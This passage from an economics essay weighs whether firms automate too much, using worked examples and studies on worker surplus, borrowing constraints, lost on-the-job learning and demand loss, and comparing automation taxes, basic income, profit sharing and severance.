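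If some laid-off workers turn to burglary, the householder's loss is an externality by any definition. Whether the firm should be held responsible is less clear, since the burglar chose to break in. Greenwald and Stiglitz discuss a comparable case, a tax on alcohol to reduce car accidents. Drivers cause the accidents, but nobody can monitor how carefully each one drives, so taxing alcohol may be the next best option. They argue that judging the tax mainly requires knowing its net effect on accidents. Judging a charge on layoffs meant to prevent burglary would similarly require knowing how many extra burglaries follow from an extra layoff.

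### What missing markets change

Greenwald and Stiglitz accepted that price effects cancel out when markets are competitive and complete, but argued that such markets do not exist. Insurance is missing or partial, and people know different things, in what they call "for practical purposes, all economies". They proved that price effects in such economies cause real losses, and that some tax or subsidy can almost always make everyone better off, even if the government cannot supply the missing markets.

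For workers, the most important missing market is insurance. In *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) observe that nobody can insure their earning ability, and that a market for such insurance is so impractical that people hardly miss it. An insurer would struggle to tell a carpenter who had lost his livelihood to the kits from one who had stopped looking for work.

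The carpenter example shows why this matters. Suppose that, before the kits arrive, there is an even chance they will come and nobody sells insurance against them. If they come, a carpenter will be short of money and will spend an extra dollar on rent. To have that dollar, he would give up $1.20 in a future without kits. Customers spend only a little on carpentry, so they value a dollar the same in either future.

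Now the government offers a bargain in which the carpenters together pay the customers $420 a week, whether or not the kits come. In return, if the kits come, the government will charge $1 on each kit and give the revenue to the customers.

If the kits come, the charge raises carpenters' pay from $40 to $41, which is worth $810 a week to them. After paying customers $420, they are $390 ahead, which they value at $468 because they need money more when the kits come. If the kits never come, they are $420 behind. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the carpenters accept the deal. If the kits come, customers pay $1,000 more for carpentry and get $180 back in revenue, so they are $400 behind after receiving the carpenters' $420. If the kits don't come, customers are $420 ahead, so they accept too.

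The charge still wastes $10 a week because it keeps carpenters on work that kits would do more cheaply. Both groups want it anyway because it partly makes up for the missing insurance. If those valuations stay the same however large the charge is, a charge of $4 a kit leaves the two groups the most to share. If the carpenters would give up only $1.10 for the extra dollar, the best charge is $2. If they would give up just $1, because they are fully insured or rich enough not to care, the best charge is zero, as in the original example.

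An unregulated market misses this gain because no builder has a reason to consider it. Each kit a builder buys lowers pay by a minute amount for every carpenter in the market. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that this tiny change, multiplied by the number of people it affects, does not shrink to nothing as the economy grows. With complete insurance, builders can safely ignore the total because a dollar moved from carpenters to customers does as much good as harm. Without insurance, the fall in pay takes money from people when they need it most.

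A lack of loans has a similar effect. A carpenter who expects to earn well again in three years could borrow to get by until then, but few banks lend against the future wages of someone out of work.

Imperfect information can also do harm more directly. Greenwald and Stiglitz consider employers who cannot judge applicants individually and hire from a pool knowing only its average quality. People who change the makeup of the pool affect what these employers get when they hire, but have no reason to take that into account. Greenwald and Stiglitz also note that the time one person spends looking for a job depends on how many others are looking, so a laid-off clerk can lengthen everyone else's search. Their 1986 proof assumed that markets clear, which rules out ordinary unemployment. In a later paper they dropped that assumption and found that economies with job search, or with firms that pay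 above the market rate to get more effort, are generally inefficient too. They argue that some unemployment may be unavoidable, but that there is no reason to expect the market to produce the right amount.

### What a defender of the pollution argument has to show

This is a serious answer to the objection, but it does not show that firms automate too much. The theorem establishes that some tax or subsidy would help, but not whether it should discourage or encourage automation.

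Lee and Zeckhauser show how easily the direction can change. In their example, two groups of producers make different goods and must choose how to produce them, without insurance, before they know which of two equally likely futures will arrive. Depending on the numbers, everybody gains if all the producers take more risk than they would choose for themselves, or if they all take less. The gain can also be tiny, and in the case where more risk is better, each group's expected wellbeing rises from 1.2091 to 1.2106 on the scale they use. The carpenters' bargain could also reverse. If the kits arrived just after a hurricane, when the customers were families without a roof, an extra dollar might matter more to the customers than to the carpenters, and the same reasoning would favour a subsidy for kits.

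Missing insurance also affects hatters and makers of old-fashioned kettles as much as clerks replaced by software. Anyone who uses it to justify charging firms for automation has to accept charges on many ordinary changes in the economy, or show that automation is different, perhaps because it displaces more people at once. Greenwald and Stiglitz concede that their clear policy advice comes from models with a single imperfection, and that the advice would no longer be simple in an economy with several.

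A defender of step three therefore needs to name a friction, meaning a specific way in which the market falls short of the ideal. The defender must then show that this friction leads to too much automation rather than too little, and estimate how much harm it adds for each job a firm automates. Davis and von Wachter's figure of 1.7 years' pay cannot serve as that estimate because it measures what the worker loses, including money that other people gain. A tax set at that level would repeat the mistake of the $45 charge on kits.

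Some economists have tried to meet this standard. Beraja and Zorzi point to displaced workers' inability to borrow, and calculate a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% and is phased out within 25 years. They accept that no tax would be needed on efficiency grounds if workers could insure themselves before their occupations were automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to the loss of customers' spending, but they too concede that the effect may vanish in an economy without frictions, where the lost income would return as demand.

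This does not settle whether the carpenters have been treated fairly. The customers could pay them $9,000 a week to cover their whole loss and still be $1,000 ahead, but usually nobody asks them to. Someone may think it wrong for people to grow richer at the carpenters' expense without giving anything back, and a price effect can be unjust in that way even when it is efficient. Defending that complaint requires an argument about what people owe one another, which a proof that firms automate too much would not provide.

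## When wages overstate the cost of labour, and when displaced workers cannot borrow

The last carpenter still working at $40 an hour earned no more than that hour was worth elsewhere, but many employees earn well above what they could get anywhere else. An employer who compares their wage with the price of a machine overestimates what the country gives up by keeping them in the job. This gap is one friction that could make step three of the pollution argument true. Another is that displaced workers can seldom borrow.

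### Two clerks

Suppose a billing clerk costs a firm $30 an hour and software that does the same work costs $25. The best other job she can find pays $18, which is also the value of what she would produce there. If the firm replaces her, it saves $5 an hour and she loses $12, her worker's surplus, so together they are $7 worse off. The carpenters' customers gained what the carpenters lost, but nobody gains this $7, because the software uses $25 worth of engineers' time, computers and electricity to free an hour of work worth only $18 elsewhere.

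Now suppose a clerk at another firm also costs $30 an hour but could earn $28 elsewhere.

| Each hour | Next-best job pays $18 | Next-best job pays $28 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm gains | $5 | $5 |
| Clerk loses | $12 | $2 |
| Total | –$7 | +$3 |

Both clerks lose, but only the first replacement is wasteful. Neither employer could tell the difference from its own accounts, since both save $5.

A Pigouvian tax equal to each clerk's surplus would lead the firm to the right decision in both cases. A $12 charge raises the cost of replacing the first clerk to $37, so she keeps her job, while a $2 charge raises the cost of replacing the second to $27, and the firm goes ahead. If the government charged $12 in both cases, it would save the second clerk's job as well and waste $3 an hour. A subsidy of $12 an hour for employing the first clerk would also work. Unlike a tax on machines, a subsidy can also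 address the problem that firms hire too few people into jobs that pay a surplus, even where no machine can do the work.

The first clerk could offer to stay for $24. The firm would then save a dollar compared with buying the software, and she would earn $6 more than in her next-best job. Coase described the same kind of bargain between the mill and the laundry. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, give several reasons why pay may not fall like this. Some employers pay more than they need to so that staff value the job and work hard without close supervision, and a clerk on $24 has less to lose by slacking. In other cases, a national union contract sets the wage, or licensing rules limit who may do the work.

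Labour can also look too expensive to a firm that pays low wages. Suppose a warehouse, the only large employer in a small town, employs 100 people at $20 an hour and has to offer $20.10 to attract one more. If it must pay everyone the same, hiring that person costs it $30.10 an hour, because the other 100 each get a ten-cent rise. A machine that costs $25 an hour then looks cheaper, although a willing person would do the work for $20.10. If the warehouse buys the machine, it saves $5.10 an hour but its staff miss out on $10 in rises, so the town loses $4.90 an hour even though nobody loses a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that this kind of market power has similar effects to a worker's surplus.

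### Why the best-paid jobs go first

Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, estimates how much all this mattered in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They predict that firms automate the jobs that pay the most above what the workers could earn elsewhere, which are also the jobs whose loss does the most harm. Suppose one clerk costs $30 an hour, an equally able clerk in another industry costs $22, and either would earn $18 elsewhere. Software that costs $25 an hour would replace only the first clerk, even though it could do both jobs equally well.

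To look for signs of this, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the country. They estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over from the fall in labour's share of income in industries that adopted robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and from how much routine work each group did in 1980. If firms had targeted jobs with a surplus, pay should have fallen most for the better-paid members of each group, and they found that it did. Where automation had taken 10 percentage points more of a group's tasks, pay was about 16% lower in the bottom 40% of the group's pay scale but 25 to 30% lower between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top the fall was about as small as at the bottom, perhaps because machines still could not do some of the best-paid work.

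A job can also pay well because it is unpleasant. A welder who earns $30 for dangerous work, and would be just as happy with a safe job at $18, loses nothing when a robot takes the job, and society keeps the firm's whole $5 saving. To separate danger pay from surplus, Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages using a 1977 survey of working conditions, which lowered one of their main estimates of the surplus from 37% to 28%. They also looked at how often people quit. Workers tend to stay in a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere, but danger pay gives them no such reason to stay. Automation had moved people into jobs that workers quit more often. Across their methods, the estimated surplus in the lost jobs ranged from 19 to 45% of next-best pay, with a central estimate of 35%.

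Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings alone would have raised productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that the waste cancelled 60 to 90% of that gain. The example of the clerk paid $30 an hour shows why the answer depends so much on the size of the surplus. The table uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that a machine saves 30% of the cost of labour, so the machine costs $21 an hour.

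| Surplus over next-best pay | Next-best job pays | Firm gains | Clerk loses | Total | Estimated effect of automation on US productivity, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $25.00 | $9.00 | $5.00 | +$4.00 | +1.3% |
| 35% | $22.22 | $9.00 | $7.78 | +$1.22 | +0.3% |
| 50% | $20.00 | $9.00 | $10.00 | –$1.00 | –0.47% |

The 30% saving comes from studies of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to all automation because they had no comparable figures for software or other machinery, and the net effect is very sensitive to this number. Even so, their central estimate is that automation as a whole slightly raised productivity. That supports stopping the projects that save least, but not opposing automation in general.

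Workers who lose their surplus to automation bear that loss themselves. By contrast, when automation lowers a group's basic pay, its members compete for other people's jobs, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this passes about 60% of the damage on to other groups. Automation raised the average real wage by about 0.5% over the period, and would have raised it by about 4.5% without the lost surplus.

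### A tax system that favours machines

Taxes also make labour cost the buyer more than it costs society, as with the carpenter whose customer paid $50 so that he could take home $40. Benefits do the same when workers value them at less than they cost. If a health plan costs the firm $4 an hour and a clerk would pay only $3 for it, the gap grows by $1 an hour.

Governments also tax the profits from machines, so the bias depends on the difference between the two rates. *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the effective tax rate on American labour at between 25.5 and 33.5%, depending partly on how much workers value employer-provided health care and pensions. The rate on software and equipment fell from a peak of 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, largely because Congress let firms deduct the price of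 a machine from their taxable profits sooner. The 2017 law let them deduct the full price at once. That allowance began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in 2025, so the current rate is probably closer to 5% than to 10%.

In the published version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 4.02%. Their earlier draft put the rise at 5.85%, but valued the whole change at only 0.61% of consumption. The benefit was much smaller than the rise in employment because people who work more give up time they value.

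This is better evidence for Greg Casar's complaint about the tax code than for the pollution argument. In the model Acemoglu and colleagues use, a government that sets both taxes correctly has no reason to interfere with firms' decisions to automate. A firm that replaces a clerk to avoid payroll tax is responding to a cost the government created, and the obvious remedy is to change the tax.

If the government cannot do that, Acemoglu and colleagues would rather tax automation specifically than raise taxes on all capital. A better welding robot in a plant that already uses robots displaces no welders, and it may create work for the people who assemble what it welds. A tax on all capital would discourage that investment, at a real cost. But a firm that is only just willing to replace its remaining human inspectors would save almost nothing by doing so, so stopping it with an automation tax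 costs the country little and keeps the inspectors employed.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi argue for slowing automation even though every worker in their model earns exactly what the last hour of work produces. Their argument depends instead on the losses from automation arriving before the gains.

When firms automate an occupation, its pay falls and its workers start looking to leave. Moving takes time because chances to move come at random, and some of those who move are out of work for a few months while they search or retrain. Everyone who changes occupation also permanently loses 18% of their productivity because their skills don't fully transfer. Workers' income therefore drops at first and later partly recovers. Workers who expect this would want to borrow now and repay later, and those who can't must cut their spending most in the years when they are poorest. Beraja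 and Zorzi cite research showing that people who lose their jobs do try to borrow, but often can't borrow enough to keep up their spending or pay for retraining.

Firms weigh present costs against future profits using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who have no trouble borrowing. Suppose that one more automation project would cut a displaced worker's pay by $100 this year and raise it by $102 next year, while everyone else breaks even. At an interest rate of 2% the two amounts cancel, so the project looks harmless to the firm. But a worker who is behind with the rent might need $130 next year to make up for losing $100 now. To her, next year's $102 is worth only about $78 today, so the project costs her about $22, with no offsetting gain to anyone else.

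A tax that delays the project gives her the $100 when she needs it most, in effect replacing the loan she could not get. This is why Beraja and Zorzi can recommend the tax even to a government with no interest in reducing inequality. Automation also makes displaced workers poorer in the long run, but Beraja and Zorzi weight people's welfare so that a permanent transfer from one group to another counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Other economists justify taxing robots as a way to reduce inequality, and accept some lost output in return. A government that wanted to reduce inequality would have a further reason to adopt Beraja and Zorzi's tax.

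Slower automation hurts workers in other occupations, because their work becomes more valuable as firms automate the rest. In theory, the government could offset this by also discouraging displaced workers from moving into those occupations, which would keep pay there higher. Beraja and Zorzi prove that the two measures together can make displaced workers better off without making the others worse off. Programmes that try to steer people between jobs have a mixed record, so the paper's numerical estimates include only the tax, which on its own leaves some people worse off.

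For those estimates, Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to the American economy since 1980, treating routine occupations, which employed 56% of workers in 1980, as the ones that firms could automate. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax and in 22 years with the best tax. The tax falls on investment in automation and peaks after a decade at 6.5%, which they round to 7% in their introduction. The welfare changes below are given as the percentage change in lifetime consumption that would matter as much to people.

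| Group | Effect of the tax on welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | –0.19% |
| New generations of workers | –0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

The total gain is small but fairly stable. It stays between 0.19% and 0.29% when Beraja and Zorzi assume that workers have less savings, that moving is harder, or that machines wear out twice as fast, as AI software might. The gain grows if pay in automated occupations falls behind faster than it did in the American data, so rapid displacement by AI would strengthen the case.

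In the model, the government returns the tax revenue to the firms, so displaced workers receive none of it and firms as a group pay nothing on net. The tax helps only by slowing automation, which is very different from what most people mean when they say that firms should pay.

Beraja and Zorzi also estimated the cost of helping displaced workers as much as the tax does by topping up their wages instead. The average worker in an automated occupation would need $19,116, about three and a half months of average pay. The total comes to roughly $1.1 trillion, some of which would be covered by taxing other workers. Over the same period, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade would spend about $27.6 billion at its 2022 budget. The comparison shows how little the United States spends on displaced workers, but not that paying them would waste more than the tax does.

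### Juniors who no longer learn the job

Neither argument has much bearing on graduates who never get a first job. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, people starting work can choose any occupation, so automation shuts none of them out. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, starts with how people become senior. Lawyers learn to advise clients by spending years reviewing contracts and looking up precedents. If software does that work, the next generation of lawyers has fewer chances to learn.

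A firm has little reason to count this cost, because juniors take their skills with them when they change employers. Juniors might accept lower pay in return for the experience, as apprentices do. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that this would not solve the problem, because in their model how fast people learn depends on how much work firms across the economy leave to juniors. No single junior can change that by accepting lower pay.

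In their model, cheaper technology also has an opposite effect, because it helps experienced managers develop new products and services that create tasks for juniors. Where learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms automate little, juniors learn quickly, and the managers they become create more work for the next generation. In the other, firms automate a lot, few people learn, and there are too few good managers to create new work. Cheaper technology makes people better off in the first state and worse off in the second. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so employers would have little reason to prefer the first.

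Even here, taxing the technology itself could backfire, because the tax would also discourage managers from using it to create new work. Afrouzi and colleagues would instead tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise spending on new ones at the same rate.

A shortage of experienced workers would not prove that the market had failed. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes an economy with no frictions in which automating junior work can still lower long-run output. When the machines save little, they raise senior pay by about as much as they lower junior pay. But senior pay comes later, and at a 5% discount rate an extra $10,000 in twenty years is worth only about $3,800 now. The career becomes less attractive, fewer people enter it, and eventually there are fewer experienced workers. Yet any policy that prevented this would hurt somebody,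 including today's senior staff, who get the higher pay without having worked for the lower junior wages.

Asriyan and colleagues also found that American industries in which robots took over mainly junior tasks lost more jobs, ended up with older workers and had a wider pay gap between young and old. Afrouzi and colleagues' account also predicts this pattern, so the finding cannot settle which of the two accounts is right.

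### What would undo these results

Acemoglu and Restrepo's result fails if pay in a threatened job falls far enough for the worker to keep it. To check for this, they estimated the lost surplus in two ways, from changes in pay within each group and from people's moves out of well-paid jobs. If workers had kept their jobs by accepting lower pay, the second estimate would have been small. The two estimates were similar, so pay had not fallen enough to save the jobs.

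Replacing the first clerk is wasteful only if the software costs between $18 and $30 an hour. If it costs $2, the firm saves $28, the clerk still loses $12, and society gains $16. Very cheap AI would therefore weaken the argument that firms automate too much, but the clerk would lose just as much, and the firm could much more easily afford to compensate her. If AI displaced so many clerks at once that the next-best job paid only $10, replacing them would be wasteful over a wider range of prices, though still not at $2.

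The estimates of the tax bias depend heavily on how readily savers and manufacturers supply more capital when it earns a better return. Acemoglu and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.67, meaning that a 1% higher return leads to 0.67% more capital. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, pointed to another study that puts the figure between 6 and 14. If that range is closer to the truth, taxing machines reduces investment far more, and the best tax on capital is much lower. Zwick also questioned the 10% tax rate on capital and the assumption that firms can always raise money to invest. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes a simpler objection to similar research, which treats self-checkout tills as displacing cashiers without making anyone more productive and so leaves out whatever the cashiers do next.

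Beraja and Zorzi's argument for taxing automation assumes that displaced workers expect their income to recover. If the loss were immediate and permanent, workers would have no higher future income to borrow against, and a loan would not help. Campaigners can use the lasting losses of the Pennsylvania workers to show how much harm a layoff does, but the more lasting the harm, the weaker this particular argument for a tax. Beraja and Zorzi also point out that AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. If the government could give displaced workers enough money when they needed it, there would be no need to slow automation on their behalf.

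The learning model assumes that people learn only from tasks they do themselves. If juniors learned as much from checking a program's work as from doing their own, automation would not slow them down. But in an early experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned some people to work with AI, and those people picked up fewer of the skills they would need to advance. Where on-the-job learning matters less, Afrouzi and colleagues' model has only one possible outcome, so there is no trap.

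## When laid-off workers are also the firms' customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas start from a loss that firms inflict on one another, whereas the arguments about surplus, borrowing and learning start from a loss that workers suffer. Laid-off workers spend less, so a firm that automates shrinks the market it sells to, but most of the lost sales would have gone to its competitors. In their model, this lost spending, or demand loss, leaves the firms' owners poorer than they need be, so even a government that cared only about profits would want to slow automation.

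### Seven firms and their customers

The model has one industry of identical firms. Each firm decides once, simultaneously with the others, what share of its jobs to automate with software. The values below come from one of the paper's illustrations, scaled up so that each firm has 100 jobs that each pay $100 a day.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Daily wage for one job | $100 |
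| c | Daily cost of software that does the job | $30 |
| s = w – c | Cost saving on each automated job | $70 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost pay that a displaced worker gets back from new work or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 – η)w | Demand loss from each automated job | $35 |
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting software into the firm rises | $100, so the 1st job costs $1 a day to convert, the 50th $50 and the 100th $100 |

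A firm is deciding whether to automate its 40th job. The software saves $70 a day and costs $40 to integrate. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by $35. Every firm keeps its output unchanged and the price falls until everything sells, so the seven firms share the loss equally, at $5 each. The firm that cut the job comes out $25 ahead, while its six competitors lose $30 between them.

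The firm keeps automating until the next job would cost as much to convert as it brings in. If α is the share of jobs automated, the last one costs kα to convert, so the firm stops where kα = s – ℓ/N. That gives

α = (s – ℓ/N)/k = (70 – 5)/100 = 65%.

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and choose

α = (s – ℓ)/k = (70 – 35)/100 = 35%.

| Per firm, each day | No automation | 35 jobs automated | 65 jobs automated |
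|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages, less cost of software | $0 | $2,450 | $4,550 |
| Cost of fitting the software in | $0 | $612.50 | $2,112.50 |
| Sales lost when all firms do the same | $0 | $1,225 | $2,275 |
| Change in profit | $0 | +$612.50 | +$162.50 |
| Income of the original 100 workers | $10,000 | $7,550 | $5,450 |

When every firm automates 65 jobs instead of 35, each firm's owners lose $450 a day and its workers lose $2,100. Firms automate 65 jobs even if they foresee these losses, because competitors' layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it also lays off workers. Its most profitable choice is therefore to automate 65 jobs whatever its competitors do.

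The figure of 35 maximises profit and gives no weight to workers. On these numbers, a government that valued a dollar of workers' income at just 50 cents of profit would allow no automation. So most of the case for restraint here comes from workers' lost pay, and the loss of demand adds less.

### Why competition makes it worse

The gap between how much firms automate and how much would maximise their joint profit is ℓ(1 – 1/N)/k. It grows with the number of firms, N, because each bears a smaller share of the loss.

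| Number of firms | Lost sales that fall on the firm itself, per job | Jobs each firm automates | Jobs that maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52 or 53 | 35 |
| 7 | $5.00 | 65 | 35 |
| 100 | $0.35 | nearly 70 | 35 |

A monopolist has no gap because it loses all $35 itself. This is a weak argument for monopoly because the model fixes output, so a monopolist cannot do the usual harm of selling less at a higher price. A real monopolist would also ignore the sales that its layoffs cost firms in other industries.

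If software costs nothing to integrate, firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by acting selfishly but all would do better if none did. Suppose the software costs $80 a day for each job it replaces, saving the firm only $20. A firm that automates alone saves $2,000 a day and loses $500 of sales, so it gains $1,500. If all seven automate, each saves $2,000 but loses $3,500 of sales, leaving it $1,500 a day worse off than if none had. A firm that holds back while the others automate does even worse, because it loses $3,000 of sales and saves nothing. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, the writer John Ganz (2026) recognises Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into choices that make sense for each but hurt them all, and he thinks a tax is too mild an answer.

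More capable AI widens the gap. If software produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm can also automate to take market share from its competitors. When every firm does this, market shares end up unchanged, but each firm has automated more jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not conclude that better AI makes people worse off overall, because their measure of welfare counts only money incomes and so leaves out the benefit of the lower prices that extra output brings.

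### What each remedy does in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy by whether it changes a firm's decision about its next job. With the numbers above, the results are:

| Policy | Jobs each firm automates | Jobs that maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| Basic income for everyone | 65 | 35 |
| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 |
| All profits shared with workers | 61 | 35 |
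| Agreement among six of the seven firms | 40 in the six, 65 in the seventh | 35 |
| Retraining or benefits that replace 60% of lost pay | 67 | 50 |
| Tax of $30 on each automated job | 35 | 35 |

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, employed or not, adds a fixed amount to the industry's sales. Every firm earns more, but automating the 65th job still saves a firm $70 and costs it $5 of sales. Higher sales also draw new firms into the industry, which can widen the gap. Santens (2026), in *Economists Just “Proved” UBI Can’t Stop AI Layoffs*, objects that the model treats basic income as a constant, when people with more to spend might pay extra for things made by humans and so give firms a reason to keep human workers. Wage insurance, which tops up a displaced worker's lower pay, goes only to people who lose their jobs, so it reduces the demand loss directly.

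A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A firm that pays a fifth of its profit in tax keeps four-fifths of whatever it gains by automating another job, so any job that was worth automating before the tax still is. On this account, Chan and Li's plan to tax AI profits and spend the money on retraining would help only through the retraining.

Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the industry's customers, but even sharing all profits lowers the number of automated jobs only from 65 to 61. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back about seven cents in sales.

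Retraining narrows the gap mostly by making automation less harmful. When displaced workers recover 60% of their pay, firms automate slightly more than before, but the number that maximises joint profit rises from 35 to 50. If workers recovered all their pay, the gap would close. If they moved on to better-paid work, firms would automate too little, and a subsidy would be justified.

### Why the firms cannot agree to stop

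Seven firms that lose money by racing to automate have a reason to make a pact. If they all agree to automate only 35 jobs each, each earns an extra $612.50 a day. A firm that breaks the agreement and automates 65 jobs earns an extra $1,062.50, while the other six drop to $462.50 each. Every firm therefore gains by leaving the pact, and if only some firms join, the rest can profit from their restraint.

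A binding contract could fix this if the firms could enforce it. But a firm cannot easily see how much work a competitor has automated, and the more firms there are, the easier it is to cheat unnoticed. Threats to retaliate are also weak, because a firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its systems cannot easily undo the decision. Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down when it involves too many people. A merger of all seven firms would solve the problem but create a monopoly.

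Bargaining between a firm and its own staff does not account for competitors' losses, because the competitors take no part in it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that severance pay narrows, but does not close, the gap between the number of jobs firms automate and the number that would maximise their joint profit. But severance also makes each layoff more expensive, as a tax does. In the example, a legal duty to pay each displaced worker about $32 a day would reduce the number of jobs each firm automates to 35. A gap remains in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's analysis only because severance is itself a cost to firms, which lowers the number that maximises their joint profit to 19. Someone who wants firms to stop at 35 and the money to go to displaced workers could therefore choose severance over a tax.

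The automation tax that exactly closes the gap equals the part of the demand loss that falls on competitors, ℓ(1 – 1/N), or $30 a job here. A firm then gains $70 – $5 – $30 = $35 from each job before the cost of fitting the software in, and stops after automating 35 jobs. The government collects $1,050 a day from each firm. If it returns the money to all firms in equal flat payments, each keeps the full $612.50 gain. If it keeps the money, the firms' owners end up poorer than with no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on the displaced workers, partly because successful retraining would shrink the demand loss and allow the tax to fall over time.

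The ranking depends on AI being fairly hard to install. Suppose the hundredth job cost only $30 to convert instead of $100. Firms deciding together would gain $35 per job before conversion costs, so they would automate all 100 jobs, as would firms acting alone. A $30 tax would change nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the remaining problem in such an economy is who gets the income, and for that case they recommend the two policies that failed before, a profit tax and a basic income funded by it.

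### How much spending disappears

The example assumes that displaced workers recover only 30% of their pay, but the Pennsylvania workers recovered about 75% in the long run. At 75%, the demand loss falls from $35 to $12.50 a job. Firms would automate about 68 jobs, the number that maximises joint profit would be between 57 and 58, and the right tax would be about $11. A $30 tax would then cost each firm $186 a day in joint profit, more than three times the $57 lost to excess automation with no tax. Workers would recover a smaller share in the months just after a layoff, or if AI displaced a great many people at once.

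Half their income is also a lot for workers to spend on the products of the industry that employs them. If insurance clerks spent 5% of their income on insurance, the demand loss would be $3.50 a job and the tax $3. The rest of their lost spending would hurt grocers, landlords and garages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of a single industry therefore understates the harm, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. They may be right, but then the size of the tax depends on how spending changes across the whole economy.

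In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, firms would automate 61 jobs instead of 65.

Wages could also fall. If layoffs pushed pay down to $60 a day, automating a job would save only $30, and firms would automate 27 jobs, though automating 9 would maximize their joint profit. If pay fell to $30 a day, the price of the software, no firm would automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this cure Pyrrhic, since the people who kept their jobs would earn no more than the software costs.

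### Where the missing money goes

In the model, the firms make the same quantity after the layoffs as before and cut the price until it sells, so the $35 they lose is $35 that their remaining customers save. This looks very much like a price effect. Adding up workers' income and owners' profits leaves out those customers' gain. The harm would be more than a price effect if firms sold less instead of cutting prices, leaving staff and machines idle. Even then, the loss might be smaller than the missing sales, as it was for the diner, though in a deep slump the diner's cook might have no other work.

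Automation in the example wastes resources because of the worker's surplus, as it did with the clerk whose next-best job paid $18. If the $30 that a displaced worker recovers is pay from a new job, the firm has spent $30 on software, plus the cost of integrating it, to free labour worth $30 elsewhere. That waste would exist even if the workers had never bought anything from these firms.

Economists have raised a broader objection to a similar scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini published in February 2026. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that all output is somebody's income. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owners receive the revenue, spend part of it and save the rest, and those savings fund investment. He cites the hundreds of billions of dollars that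 technology companies are spending on data centres as an example of such investment. His point also applies to *The AI Layoff Trap*, where nobody spends the $30 a day that firms pay for software.

The objection is that lower interest rates can make up for the lost spending. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who save more. The extra savings push interest rates down, and lower rates encourage other people to build houses, buy equipment and borrow to spend. In an economy without frictions, rates fall until this new spending replaces what was lost. The supermarket where the laid-off clerks shopped still loses sales, but other businesses, such as builders, gain them.

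In an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners buy luxuries and financial assets, and that firms making everyday goods cannot quickly switch to selling yachts. This explains why particular firms lose customers for good, but it does not show that the country as a whole loses, because yacht builders gain, just as other shops gain when people stop buying hats.

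In their better reply, they accept the objection for an economy without frictions but name two cases in which it fails. In the first, interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall far enough, so the missing spending reduces output and leaves workers idle. In the second, displaced workers cannot borrow against their future pay, so lower rates do not help them. Beraja and Zorzi use this second friction to justify their tax, and it does not depend on a race between firms.

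This is a large change from the first version of March 2026, in which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that the externality persists even when "credit markets are complete". They also wrote that firms in highly competitive markets automate twice as many jobs as is efficient. The June version limits that figure to AI that is costly to install relative to what it saves. Its abstract no longer says that "only" an automation tax can solve the problem, although the text still ranks the tax as the one full correction.

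Interest rates can fall to near zero, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, but they are usually higher. MacDonell, a critic of the Citrini scenario quoted by Finviz, argues that the American economy is far from that point and that the Federal Reserve has room to cut rates. A tax on automation justified by near-zero rates would make sense only in slumps, when the government could also replace the missing spending itself, for example with a basic income. Once total spending recovered, this reason for the tax would be gone, which makes the low ranking of basic income harder to defend.

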